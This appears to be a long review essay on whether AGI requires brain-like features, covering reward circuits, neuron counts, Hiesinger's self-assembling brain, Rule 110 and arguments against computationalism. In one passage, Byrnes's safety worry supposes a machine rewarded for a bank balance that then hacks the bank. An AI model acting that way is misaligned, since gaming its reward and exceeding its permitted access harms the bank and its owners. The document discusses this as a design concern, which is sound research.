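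Two atlases of the mouse brain support the prediction. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) sorted 4.4 million cell nuclei into 4,998 clusters by gene activity. It found the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla (the lower brainstem). *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) found 5,322 clusters with a similar distribution, even though it sampled far more cells from the cortex and related areas. Human brains may be similar. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* cites an atlas in which an unusually varied group, the "splatter neurons", was most abundant in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain and least abundant in the part of the brain that includes the cortex.

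The overall pattern is better supported than the individual clusters. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) compared the two mouse atlases and found that only 2,009 clusters in each had a clear counterpart in the other. Agreement was especially poor in the hypothalamus, which is central to Byrnes's theory. But the number of clusters per region was closely correlated between the atlases (0.91), so the hypothalamus and brainstem probably do have more varied cells, even if the exact number of types is uncertain.

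This variety is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain mainly serve survival functions such as feeding and reproduction, and that their specialised circuits have changed little during evolution. The upper parts, which handle cognition and skilled movement, expanded and diversified faster. If that is right, it counts against Marblestone's view, because circuits that hardly changed can't explain why some mammals became much better learners than others. He could answer that a few new rewards, such as one for paying attention to one's elders, would need only a few new cells. That may be so, but counting cell types in mice won't show whether it is. Many of those cells may also have nothing to do with reward, since the brainstem controls breathing and reflexes too.

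### Many teaching signals

Fruit flies give more direct evidence that a brain can have several training signals. A fly uses a structure called the mushroom body to learn which smells predict food or danger. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* identifies 15 compartments in this structure and 20 types of neuron that supply them with dopamine, a chemical that carries reward and punishment signals. Each type reaches only one or two compartments, so different signals can train different parts of the structure. However, according to *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila*, the dopamine neurons of one compartment are necessary for learning from electric shock, heat and bitter taste alike, so the 20 types don't amount to 20 separate rewards.

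Songbirds show that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that the bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. No genome could contain a particular tutor's song, so selection must have supplied a general rule for copying one. This is good evidence for flexible rewards but weaker evidence for Thought Assessors, because comparing a note with a memory isn't the same as predicting an inborn reaction.

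Both men acknowledge that much remains unproven. Byrnes is firmly convinced of the inborn detectors and the predictors, but calls his accounts of particular social instincts "oversimplified at best". Marblestone writes that the theory is "far from validated in its details" and that testing it without a better map of the brain would be somewhat like searching without knowing what to look for. He told Patel that his emphasis on reward functions was a hunch. The evidence supports the more modest claim that brains have many inborn training signals, some of which respond to learned things, but it doesn't show that these signals are what separates a human from a mouse.

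### More neurons

Byrnes concludes that flexible behaviour needs a very large learning subsystem as well as a good steering subsystem. His evidence is that the telencephalon, which contains most of the learning subsystem, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's.

Brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex. An African elephant has about 257 billion, but only 5.6 billion are in its cortex, and nearly all the rest are in the cerebellum. Neuron density also varies between species. Rodent brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh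 about 35 kg. Primate brains can add neurons while gaining much less weight.

On these figures, humans have an exceptional number of cortical neurons because they have a large primate brain, and primate brains fit neurons into less space. Patel raised this work as possible evidence that primates had evolved a cortex that scales better. Marblestone answered "maybe" and said he didn't know the subject deeply. He leans towards thinking that a mouse's cortex is already much like ours, and that humans gained more of it along with instincts that made the extra cortex worth having.

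A few genetic changes could be enough to enlarge a brain, much as a programmer can turn a six-layer network into an eight-layer one by changing a number. One candidate is ARHGAP11B, a gene that arose from a partial copy of an older gene after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. It increases the number of cells that produce cortical neurons. Heide and colleagues (2020) found that marmoset fetuses given the gene developed a larger and more folded cortex. Xing and colleagues (2021) found that mice carrying it had a larger cortex and more flexible memories. The mouse result matters because it links a larger cortex to something like adaptability in living animals. But the gene may have changed more than the number of neurons, and the gain was tiny compared with the gap between mice and people.

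Pilot whales are a difficulty for the neuron-count explanation. Wack and his co-author Paul Werbos cite a count of about 37 billion neurons in the pilot whale neocortex, more than twice the human number. If intelligence depended only on the number of cortical neurons, pilot whales should be more intelligent than we are. This doesn't refute the explanation, because researchers made the count by a different method from Herculano-Houzel's, and nobody has found a fair way to compare a whale's intelligence with a person's.

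### New organisation

Wack and Werbos trace the differences between rodent, primate, human and cetacean intelligence to the way each brain learns from its errors. In 1974 Werbos developed backpropagation, the method that most artificial networks use to work out how each weight contributed to an error. He and Wack think that brains also depend on such feedback signals and that larger brains need new ways of delivering them.

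Their argument starts with the resources that connections between neurons use. Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter contains the long fibres between them. Across 59 species of mammal, the volume of white matter is proportional to the volume of grey matter raised to the power of 1.23, so a brain with ten times the grey matter has about 17 times the white matter. White matter has less than 7% of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals, but nearly 80% in whales and elephants. A brain that grew without changing its design would use a growing share of its space and energy for communication.

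Wack and Werbos propose four levels of organisation:

- **Rodents** have the basic mammalian cortex and learn only from their own experience.
- **Primates** also have mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. They economise on long connections. With ten times as many neurons, a primate brain needs about 12 times the white matter, whereas a rodent brain needs about 100 times.
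- **Humans** have cortical neurons that cost less energy to run. Researchers who compared ten species found that nine followed the same rule for the density of ion channels, the pores through which neurons pass electrical current. Human neurons had far fewer than the rule predicts. Wack and Werbos suggest that the saving went into long-range connections.
- **Cetaceans**, the whales and dolphins, lack the layer of cortex where sensory signals arrive in land mammals, and must route those signals differently.

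These anatomical differences are real, but their link to intelligence is much less certain. Songbirds learn from their elders without a primate's cortex, so learning from others can't depend on the primate arrangement. Nobody has recorded activity inside a whale's brain during complex behaviour. Wack and Werbos also say that they rank architectures, not cognition, so their hierarchy can't show that an animal at one level adapts better than one at the level below.

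M. E. Bitterman gave animals a choice between two options and repeatedly switched which one earned the reward. Rats adjusted better with each new switch, but fish did not, however much training they had. The rats had learned something about the kind of problem they faced, which is close to what adaptability means. However, rat and fish brains differ in both size and organisation, so the experiment doesn't show which of these explains the result.

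Comparisons among primates suggest that both the size and the proportions of a brain matter for cognition. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* reports that primates whose outer parts of the cerebellum were larger than expected for the size of its middle also scored higher on a general measure of cognition. However, a correlation across species can't show which change caused the other.

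Growth and reorganisation may be hard to separate because reorganisation made growth possible. A large brain with a rodent's wiring would be far too heavy, so primates had to limit connections before they could have many more neurons. *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain* suggests that complex human abilities may come from expanding and diversifying mechanisms that even insects have, without any entirely new ones, which is consistent with both growth and reorganisation.

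There also seems to be more than one workable brain design. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* concludes that whales and dolphins reached a level of cognitive complexity similar to that of primates, although their cortex evolved very differently. Crows plan their calls and pass on knowledge of dangerous people without a layered neocortex. These examples are evidence against the view that AGI must copy the organisation of the human brain.

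### What would engineers have to find?

If brains came to learn well mainly by gaining neurons, their evolution supports scaling AI. Engineers already have a network that learns, and they can enlarge it without knowing how the cortex grows. The support is limited, because brains could grow only after their connections required fewer resources. AI has a comparable problem. In a standard language model, every piece of text interacts with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation for those interactions. Wack and Werbos compare the primate solution to designs that engineers already use, in which each part of a network communicates with only some of the others.

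If brain organisation mattered most, builders would need to find new architectures. Wack and Werbos offer their levels as a roadmap and say that most current AI has the rodent architecture. That claim is hard to reconcile with language models, which learn mainly from what other minds have written. Wack and Werbos also acknowledge that what a language model can do across a wide range of tasks depends more on its training text than on its architecture, which makes their roadmap look less necessary.

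If Marblestone is right, researchers should look for reward functions, and he thinks the brain is a good place to look. But engineers can often write a reward function without any neuroscience. They can reward a program for winning at chess or Go, or for writing code that passes tests. They can also have a machine learn the reward. In a common method for training chatbots, people choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. The second network is rather like a Thought Assessor that learns from human judges instead of the hypothalamus.

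Byrnes concedes much of this. He doubts that language models will become AGI and expects researchers to develop something more like a brain, with a steering subsystem. But he thinks this subsystem might need little more than curiosity and an inborn attraction to human speech and activity, and a program that recognises speech is easy to make. He says a competent researcher might find suitable drives within a couple of attempts, though it might also be very hard. He doesn't think general intelligence requires human social instincts, because people with very different social instincts are all generally intelligent.

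Byrnes studies those instincts mainly for safety reasons. An engineer could easily reward a machine for increasing a bank balance, and this might work well until the machine became able to hack the bank. Byrnes hopes that understanding how people come to care about one another would help engineers design better rewards. That is a reason to understand the biology before building AGI, but it concerns whether AGI would be safe, not whether it could be built.

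Marblestone's thesis would matter more for building AGI if the brain's rewards explained why people learn from so much less data than language models. A well-chosen sequence of rewards could plausibly spare a learner a lot of wasted experience, but so could a better architecture or learning rule. Marblestone told Patel that these questions are too entangled to answer with current neuroscience. Neither he nor Byrnes points to an experiment in which a machine given brain-like rewards learned from as little experience as a child.

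## Can an intelligent network be had without growing it?

Zador, Marblestone and Byrnes all expect engineers to take something from the finished brain, such as a wiring rule or a reward, and build it into a machine. Peter Robin Hiesinger, who studies how genes wire fruit fly brains at the Free University of Berlin, thinks this leaves out the process that made the brain. He set out his argument in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (Princeton University Press, 2021). According to the publisher's summary, any neural network, biological or artificial, has to acquire its information step by step, which takes time and energy. Brains do this by growing, and Hiesinger does not think there is a shortcut.

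### How a brain grows

Zador calls the genome's wiring instructions "blueprints". Hiesinger thinks the word is misleading because a genome, unlike a blueprint, doesn't show the finished object. In the podcast interview *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (Brain Inspired, 2022), he compares the genome to an apple seed. He says people know what will grow from the seed only because they have seen it happen before. A biologist who had read all of its DNA, but had no other organism to compare it with, could not work out the shape of the tree. Hiesinger admits that this is controversial and that some geneticists are more optimistic.

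His reason is that the genome and its products keep changing each other. Nearly every cell in the body has the same DNA, but different cells read different parts of it. Some of the proteins a cell makes attach to the DNA and change which genes the cell reads next. A particular set of genes might become active only when 30 or so proteins are in the cell together, and the products of those genes then make other steps possible. Some steps can happen at only one moment in the embryo's life.

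Growth can also lay down the routes that nerve fibres follow. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that dividing cells pass on patterns of gene activity to their descendants, so that cell lineage produces gradients of gene activity across the tissue. Growing fibres would follow these gradients, so the genome would not need to specify each fibre's destination.

The effect of a mutation in a system like this is very hard to predict. Hiesinger imagines a mutation that makes a common metabolic enzyme 5% more active. The heart and kidneys are unaffected, but in the brain one neuron may have slightly less time to form a certain kind of connection, so it makes fewer of that kind and more of another. Nobody looking for "wiring genes" would have picked out that enzyme. Evolution doesn't depend on predicting the effect, because a mutation can occur and then persist if the animal does well. Hiesinger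 thinks anyone who wants to program a brain must give up control over the design in the same way.

Engineers fix an artificial network's size and layout, fill in random weights and start training. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain*, an August 2021 article based partly on an interview with Hiesinger, likens this to growing a brain to its adult size before switching it on. In a real brain, growth and learning overlap. For example, retinal waves shape the visual system before an animal can see.

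### What Rule 110 proves

Some AI researchers argue that the genome is too small to matter much, so learning must do nearly all the work. Hiesinger answers that a tiny set of instructions can produce an enormous pattern if it runs for long enough. His example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton. It consists of a row of cells, each either 1 (live) or 0, which all change together at every step. A cell's new value depends only on its own present value and those of its two neighbours:

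| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new values, read as the binary number 01101110, make 110, hence the name. Starting from a single live cell with 0s on both sides, the first six rows are:

```
     1
    11
   111
  1101
 11111
110001
```

The fourth row is 1101. The 0 just to its left has another 0 on its left and a 1 on its right, so its pattern is 001 and it becomes 1. The next four cells have the patterns 011, 110, 101 and 010, which also give 1, so the fifth row is 11111. In the sixth row the three middle cells turn to 0, because each had a live cell on both sides. This gives 110001, which few people could have guessed from the table.

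Hiesinger says that no mathematics will give row 1,000 from the rule alone, and that the only way to see it is to let the pattern grow. That takes about half a million cell updates, which a computer can do easily.

The example refutes the argument that a small genome can't matter, because eight binary digits are enough to specify a pattern that looks far more complicated than they do. The mathematician Matthew Cook also proved that Rule 110, given a suitable starting row, can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general method can therefore answer every question about what the rule will eventually do. Such a method could be used to determine whether any given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved no method can do.

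But this doesn't rule out a shortcut to row 1,000. Cook's result requires a specially prepared starting row with a repeating background, and the limit on prediction applies to predictions about an unlimited future. Any particular row is computable, and the proof leaves open whether there is a quicker way to compute rows that grow from a single live cell.

Some equally simple rules do have shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes live (1) if exactly one of its two neighbours is live, and otherwise it becomes dead (0). Starting from a single live cell, the pattern of live cells matches the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. The number of live cells after 1,000 steps is therefore 2 raised to the number of 1s in 1,000 written in binary. That is 1111101000, which has six 1s, so there are 2⁶ = 64 live cells, and the steps in between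 don't have to be worked out. One has to examine a particular step-by-step process to find out whether it has a shortcut.

Hiesinger's phrase "unfolding information" could also mislead. A thousand rows of Rule 110 would fill many pages, but the rule table, the starting cell and the number 1,000 specify them completely. Running the rule takes computation but adds no information beyond that specification. *Constructive connectomics* describes brain growth as decompression, which is a better word, although a real embryo also picks up information from chance and from its surroundings. The same paper notes that there are ways to generate a brain's wiring from compressed codes without the constraints of physical construction.

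Hiesinger relies less on the example than his slogan might suggest. He told Brain Inspired that Rule 110 is "not a good model for brain development at all", because an embryo is so much more complicated. When the host suggested that nobody could infer the growth process from DNA even in principle, Hiesinger said he didn't know.

### Other ways to get the same result

Even if he is right that nobody will ever predict a brain from a genome, it doesn't follow that growth is the only way to get a brain. Anyone can copy the digits 110001 without applying Rule 110. Different histories can also produce the same state. If the cells form a closed ring, a row of all 1s and a row of all 0s both become all 0s at the next step, so you can't tell from the new row which one came before.

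Artificial networks show the same thing on a larger scale. After a company has trained a model, it can copy the weights to thousands of machines. Every copy can do what the original does without being trained, so an individual network needs no learning history of its own. But someone had to train the original, so copying doesn't settle how the first intelligent network must come about.

That search has more than one possible target, because many different networks compute the same function. For example, the ten units in a layer can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, and if each unit keeps its connections, every order gives exactly the same outputs. Networks trained from different random weights can also end up with similar abilities and quite different weights. Builders can therefore use any network with the abilities they need, even if it differs from the one that grew in somebody's head.

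Hiesinger describes something similar in the flies he studies. Researchers can kill half the cells in a developing part of a fly's visual system, and the finished system still looks fine. The surviving cells fill the space, since each neuron follows its own program and connects with whatever partners are available. This is an excellent argument for growth as a way to build robust systems. It also means that a fly can develop a working visual system in more than one way, although all of them involve growth.

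Hiesinger calls it a pipe dream to copy a human brain the way engineers copy a network's weights. Nobody knows which information to record, and synapse strengths alone would not be enough, because diffusing chemicals change how whole regions behave. But he grants that in theory a scanner could copy every molecule, and that the result would be another brain. That is a significant concession, because the copy would have human intelligence without ever having been an embryo. Its intelligence would require a certain arrangement of molecules, however that arrangement came about.

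Part of Hiesinger's argument still holds. Nobody can write out the weights of an intelligent network directly. Finding them takes a long process in which each step depends on the one before, and no one knows how to skip to the end. But training is also such a process, since each adjustment starts from the weights the last one produced. Hiesinger himself says that deep learning and simulated evolution are alike in working from the network's final performance. "No shortcuts" in this broad sense is a reasonable description of every successful AI system, and it gives engineers no reason to imitate embryonic development.

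### Human intelligence, or intelligence at a human level?

Hiesinger's best reply is that he is talking specifically about human intelligence. In Freie Universität Berlin's *Biology as Model* (2021), a joint interview with the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller, he presents "no shortcut" as a hypothesis. He says that getting human intelligence requires the whole process of growing and learning that a human brain goes through.

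Benzmüller wanted "strong AI" that would surpass all human abilities, and he listed five levels on the way to it: solving problems, exploring the unknown, thinking abstractly, reflecting on oneself and interacting socially. A machine could reach every one of these levels without having grown. He also pointed out that researchers had already tried to simulate genomes and to let networks change their own layout.

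Hiesinger told TechTalks that "human-level intelligence" is a slightly nonsensical idea, because intelligence isn't a quantity that tasks such as chess can measure. Humans and butterflies each have their own kind of intelligence, suited to the lives they lead. To make a machine's intelligence human, he said, its builders must give it the information that makes human brains human, and for that there is "currently only one known solution and path". A few months later he went further, saying that every molecule counts. A builder who left some out might still produce something amazing, perhaps more intelligent than a person in many ways, but it wouldn't have human intelligence.

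This is probably true, but nearly by definition. If human intelligence includes every molecular detail of a human brain, only something with all those details has it. The usual definitions of AGI require human abilities or human efficiency at learning, and a machine may have either in its own way. On this reading, Hiesinger's thesis is compatible with somebody building AGI without growing anything. And the phrase "only one known path" describes what people knew in 2021.

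A more interesting version would be that human generality depends on some of those details and nobody knows which, so leaving any out would be risky. Hiesinger hinted at this in the podcast. He saw no reason to grow a network for a single task such as recognising faces, but suggested that going beyond single tasks might need the "much more effort process". That conjecture has not held up well, because the same language model can now write programs, summarise contracts and prove theorems without having been grown from a genome. His point that networks tend to lose an old skill when trained on a new one is stronger, and lasting memory was still a gap in GPT-5.

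Hiesinger doesn't always keep to the narrow claim, either. In the same interview he said that current neural networks were not "anywhere near the right path" to superintelligence, partly because no intelligent system in the known universe had ever produced one more intelligent than itself. This seems to prove little, since the first example of anything lacks a precedent, and he had just granted that people might build something that surpasses them in many ways.

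He told TechTalks that growing networks in software takes far more resources than ordinary training, so supporters of the approach need to show that evolution can produce something deep learning can't. "Such a demonstration does not yet exist," he acknowledged, though he said evolving networks worked in principle and had interesting features, such as adaptability. In January 2022 he told Brain Inspired that the results so far were never better than those of deep learning.

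He also explained why this takes so much computation. A researcher starts with a simulated genome of perhaps a few dozen genes and runs it through several hundred steps of development. The result sets the weights of a network, which the researcher then tests on a task. The researcher keeps more of the genome if the network does well and mutates more of the genome if it does badly. The cycle then repeats, including every step of development. Even a laughably simple version, in his words, takes orders of magnitude more computation than deep learning.

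The lack of a demonstration in 2021 doesn't refute him. TechTalks compares the situation to deep learning before the 2000s, which worked in theory but lacked the data and computing power to show what it could do. Researchers have grown networks that work. *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* describes one that grew in simulation from a single cell. Growth is therefore one possible route, but to show that it is necessary, someone would have to find an ability that grown networks have and trained networks cannot acquire.

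### Can a history be a requirement?

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, July 2026) offers a different reason to think that evolution matters. It lists 23 "structural constraints" on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, examines six of them in depth, including causal reasoning, having a body and passing on culture. The other 17, including "Evolutionary Dynamics", are candidates that need fuller investigation, so the paper does not claim to have established evolution as a constraint.

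The main argument is that no constraint on the list reduces to another. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that economics and psychology can't be reduced to physics because the things they describe can take so many physical forms. Money, for instance, can be coins, notes or entries in a bank's computer, which have no interesting physical property in common. Bakshi thinks the requirements for intelligence similarly belong to different levels of description. A system might reason perfectly about causes and still lack whatever a body contributes. Progress on one constraint therefore doesn't bring progress on the rest, and neither scaling alone nor any single new architecture will be enough.

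The last step doesn't follow from the others. A child's height and weight don't reduce to each other, but feeding the child increases both. Similarly, one training method might improve several distinct abilities. Bakshi treats this as something to test, and says that a single innovation with significant gains on three constraints, across at least two levels, would count against the theory.

The paper illustrates its argument with a drop in test scores that a later model has since reversed. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, but similar models then scored between single digits and about 20% on its harder successor. Bakshi sees this as the argument "in miniature", since models had used computation to beat one test without closing the gap in efficiency. But Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes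 an ARC Prize score of 95.8% on that second test for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evolution raises a further problem because it is a process, while the paper's own standard concerns properties. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. A constraint belongs on the list only if a system without the relevant property would fall short of this in some substantial class of domains. Hiesinger's molecular copier suggests that lacking an evolutionary past would not make a system fall short, since the copied person would solve the same problems as the original. The copy does owe its structure to someone whose ancestors evolved, but the same arrangement of molecules would work just as well if it had arisen by chance.

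Some things do depend on their history. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. History may also determine what a thought is about, since a person formed by chance this morning has never met the sister he seems to remember. This is relevant to one of Bakshi's better-supported constraints, that symbols must have a causal connection to the things they stand for. But Bakshi's definition is about capacity, and the person formed by chance would pass and fail the same tests as an identical person with a real past.

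So the requirement has to be the properties that evolution produced. Bakshi mentions two, the robustness and the generality of human thought. Generality can't be a requirement for general intelligence, because it is the thing to be explained. Robustness can be one, and an engineer may achieve it by any means that works. Bakshi draws nearly the same distinction about culture, granting that it is harder to show that an intelligence must take part in passing on knowledge than to show that it needs the knowledge. The same caution applies to evolution. Humans are the paper's only example of general intelligence, and Bakshi acknowledges the risk of mistaking a human trait for a universal requirement.

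In practice, a history of selection could still be required. Bakshi cites the computer scientist John Holland for the finding that selection among competing programs can produce behaviour that direct optimisation does not. If no other search method could find general intelligence, builders would have to use selection, but they wouldn't need to repeat or understand the history of animals. Researchers can settle whether selection has any such advantage by comparing it with other search methods. Bakshi leaves the question open.

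## Does it matter that brains are unlike computers?

Hiesinger looks for the obstacle to AGI in the way a brain comes about. Other critics look for it in what a brain is, living tissue in a living body, and conclude that no computer will ever do the same job. Their arguments often run three statements together:

- A brain differs from a digital computer in its construction.
- No computer can calculate what a brain does.
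- No computer can match what a brain achieves.

Almost everyone agrees that brains and computers are built differently, but computers can calculate the behaviour of many things they don't resemble, including bridges and planets, so the difference doesn't put a brain's activity beyond calculation. Even if some of that activity were beyond calculation, a machine might still get equally good results in another way, as chess programs do without thinking like grandmasters. AGI depends on whether a computer can match what people achieve. Consciousness is a separate question from intelligence, so Olkowski's argument that consciousness originates in the brainstem doesn't settle whether a machine could do what people do.

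### How different are they?

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't. According to Quanta Magazine, they were trying to explain the nervous system and accidentally laid the foundation for artificial intelligence. The units in modern artificial neural networks are only a little more elaborate. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number that depends on the total.

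A cortical neuron does much more than a single artificial unit. It receives signals at thousands of synapses along its branching fibres, called dendrites, and a dendrite can react to a cluster of signals before any reach the cell body. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate one such neuron. They trained networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the rat cortex. This took a network seven layers deep, whereas a simplified neuron without dendrites needed only one hidden unit. Most of the extra depth was due to one kind of synaptic receptor, the NMDA receptor, which passes more current when the dendrite is already active. Without it, one hidden layer was enough. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Jerusalem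 brain research centre where the team worked, puts the size of the network needed at about 600 to 900 artificial units.

Human neurons seem to be even harder for artificial networks to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models based on tissue removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours. The dendrites of a neuron from the upper layers of the human cortex can produce about 25 separate electrical spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat. A single dendrite can fire when either of two inputs arrives but not when both arrive together, a function ("exclusive or") that a standard artificial unit can't compute alone. Artificial networks imitated the human neuron less accurately than the rat one at every network depth the researchers tried.

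Imitating all 16 billion neurons of the human cortex at 600 to 900 artificial units each would take roughly 10 to 14 trillion units, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of unit. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a unit with several internal memories that fade at different rates. With a few thousand adjustable numbers, this unit matched a detailed model of the same type of neuron, while the earlier networks had needed millions. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds whole networks from such units and varies how complex each one is. Engineers can use more complex units if the complexity of real neurons turns out to matter.

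The best evidence that neurons are unlike artificial units comes from experiments in which a computer calculated what a neuron does. However, the networks in these experiments imitated models of neurons, which leave out much of what a living cell does, including how its synapses change as it learns. ELSC adds that researchers do not yet know which of these abilities the brain uses.

Brains and computers also differ as whole systems. A conventional computer stores data in one place and moves them to a processor in another. In a brain, a synapse both carries signals and, through its strength, stores part of what the animal has learned. Most neurons signal to one another by releasing chemicals, some of which, as Hiesinger noted, affect whole brain regions. Computer chips run at more than a billion cycles a second, whereas neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. The brain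 uses about 20 watts, while one NVIDIA H100, a chip that many companies have used to train language models, can draw 700. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips.

All this could make machine intelligence expensive to run, but it wouldn't make it impossible, since a machine that needs a thousand times as much power can still do the same job. According to *Questioning computationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Daniel Dennett came to suspect that competition for energy may be essential to intelligence. He compared a chip to a communist economy, in which every transistor gets its power however useless it has been, and a brain to a capitalist one, in which neurons have to work for theirs. Perhaps competition is essential, but a programmer can make the parts of a program compete for resources without making them compete for energy.

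### Is "computer" the right word?

Part of the disagreement is over what "computer" means. In *Brains as Computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argued that a computer is a programmable machine, that nobody programs a brain, and that learning and evolution do so only metaphorically. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022), think the two sides are simply using different definitions. In computer science, a computer is any physical system that could in principle compute whatever is computable, which literally includes the brain. Other disciplines use the word for a man-made device that processes its inputs in sequence, and the brain is obviously not one of those. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) mentions a definition in between, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's broader notion of computation,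 under which a brain computes without being a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, think the disagreement is about more than the word "computation". When Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation, a "computer" was a person who carried out calculations by a fixed procedure. Their theory described that activity and was not meant as a theory of the brain or the universe. Simulating a process on a computer doesn't make the process itself a computation. This is correct, and a good reason to use the word carefully. But AGI requires only that a computer produce the right results, which it might do whether or not brains produce them by computing.

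A bolder claim is that some human thinking can't be computed at all. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, gives the example of mathematicians who prove theorems that lie outside the logic of computers. John Lucas and Roger Penrose made a similar argument earlier, based on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. They argued that people can see that the statement is true, so people must be doing something that no computer does. Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, notes that there are reasons to doubt that people can do this for every such set of axioms. A program can also switch to stronger axioms, as mathematicians do. If these arguments imply that machines will fail at advanced proof, the evidence is against them, because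 AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

### Coping with an unpredictable world

Jobst Landgrebe, an entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in a 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They defend the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They are materialists and don't appeal to a soul. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and Landgrebe and Smith think nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of human intelligence.

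The obstacle is complexity in a technical sense. Landgrebe and Smith list seven features of complex systems. The parts and boundaries of such a system change, different parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act together. Outside energy keeps the system from settling down. Its behaviour depends on context, is non-ergodic, and is chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

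In an ergodic process, the average for one individual over a long time equals the average over many individuals. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows each round by a factor of

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05.

But a player who wins half the time has an average growth factor of only

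√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949.

After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 130 times the original stake, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a percent of that stake left. A few extremely lucky players account for the difference.

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a related problem. A system learns from past examples, and good results in training guarantee good results later only if the later examples come from the same distribution. They argue that this never happens, because people and their surroundings keep changing.

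However, anyone can model that gamble completely by hand, so being non-ergodic doesn't by itself put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems lack such regularity, so their case depends on the other six features. A method may also still work without a guarantee, as a person's old habits may in a foreign city.

Simon sets out the argument about coping in four steps. An "adequate" model here is one whose predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand:

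1. No computation can adequately model certain complex systems.
2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people can cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems, namely the ones around them.
4. Therefore brains are not computers.

Simon accepts the claim about modelling for the sake of argument but objects to the word "cope". If it means handling the world as well as someone with adequate models would, then people don't cope. They can't predict whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by like this, it may take only rules of thumb, which a computer can follow. Simon adds that complexity and chaos can't be enough to explain human success, since hurricanes are also complex and chaotic.

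His reply defeats the argument as it stands, but it doesn't prove that computation is enough for everything people do when they get by without a clear method. Testing that requires building the machine.

### Copying a brain

Landgrebe and Smith's other argument concerns whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain as software. In Simon's version it goes:

1. No computation can adequately model certain complex systems.
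2. The brain is one of them.
3. If no computation can adequately model a brain, nobody can emulate it faithfully enough on a computer.
4. If nobody can emulate it faithfully enough, it is not a computer.
5. Therefore brains are not computers.

Simon thinks "faithfully enough" could mean two things. It could mean duplicating one person so exactly that the copy would make all the same difficult choices. He grants that this may be impossible, just as no forecaster can say well in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit. Or it could mean producing a new example of human-level intelligence, which a program might do in the way that a simulation can produce a storm that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, nobody can duplicate an artificial neural network precisely without its exact weights, yet the network is certainly a computation. Simon also mentions that people made music with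 the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine, even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

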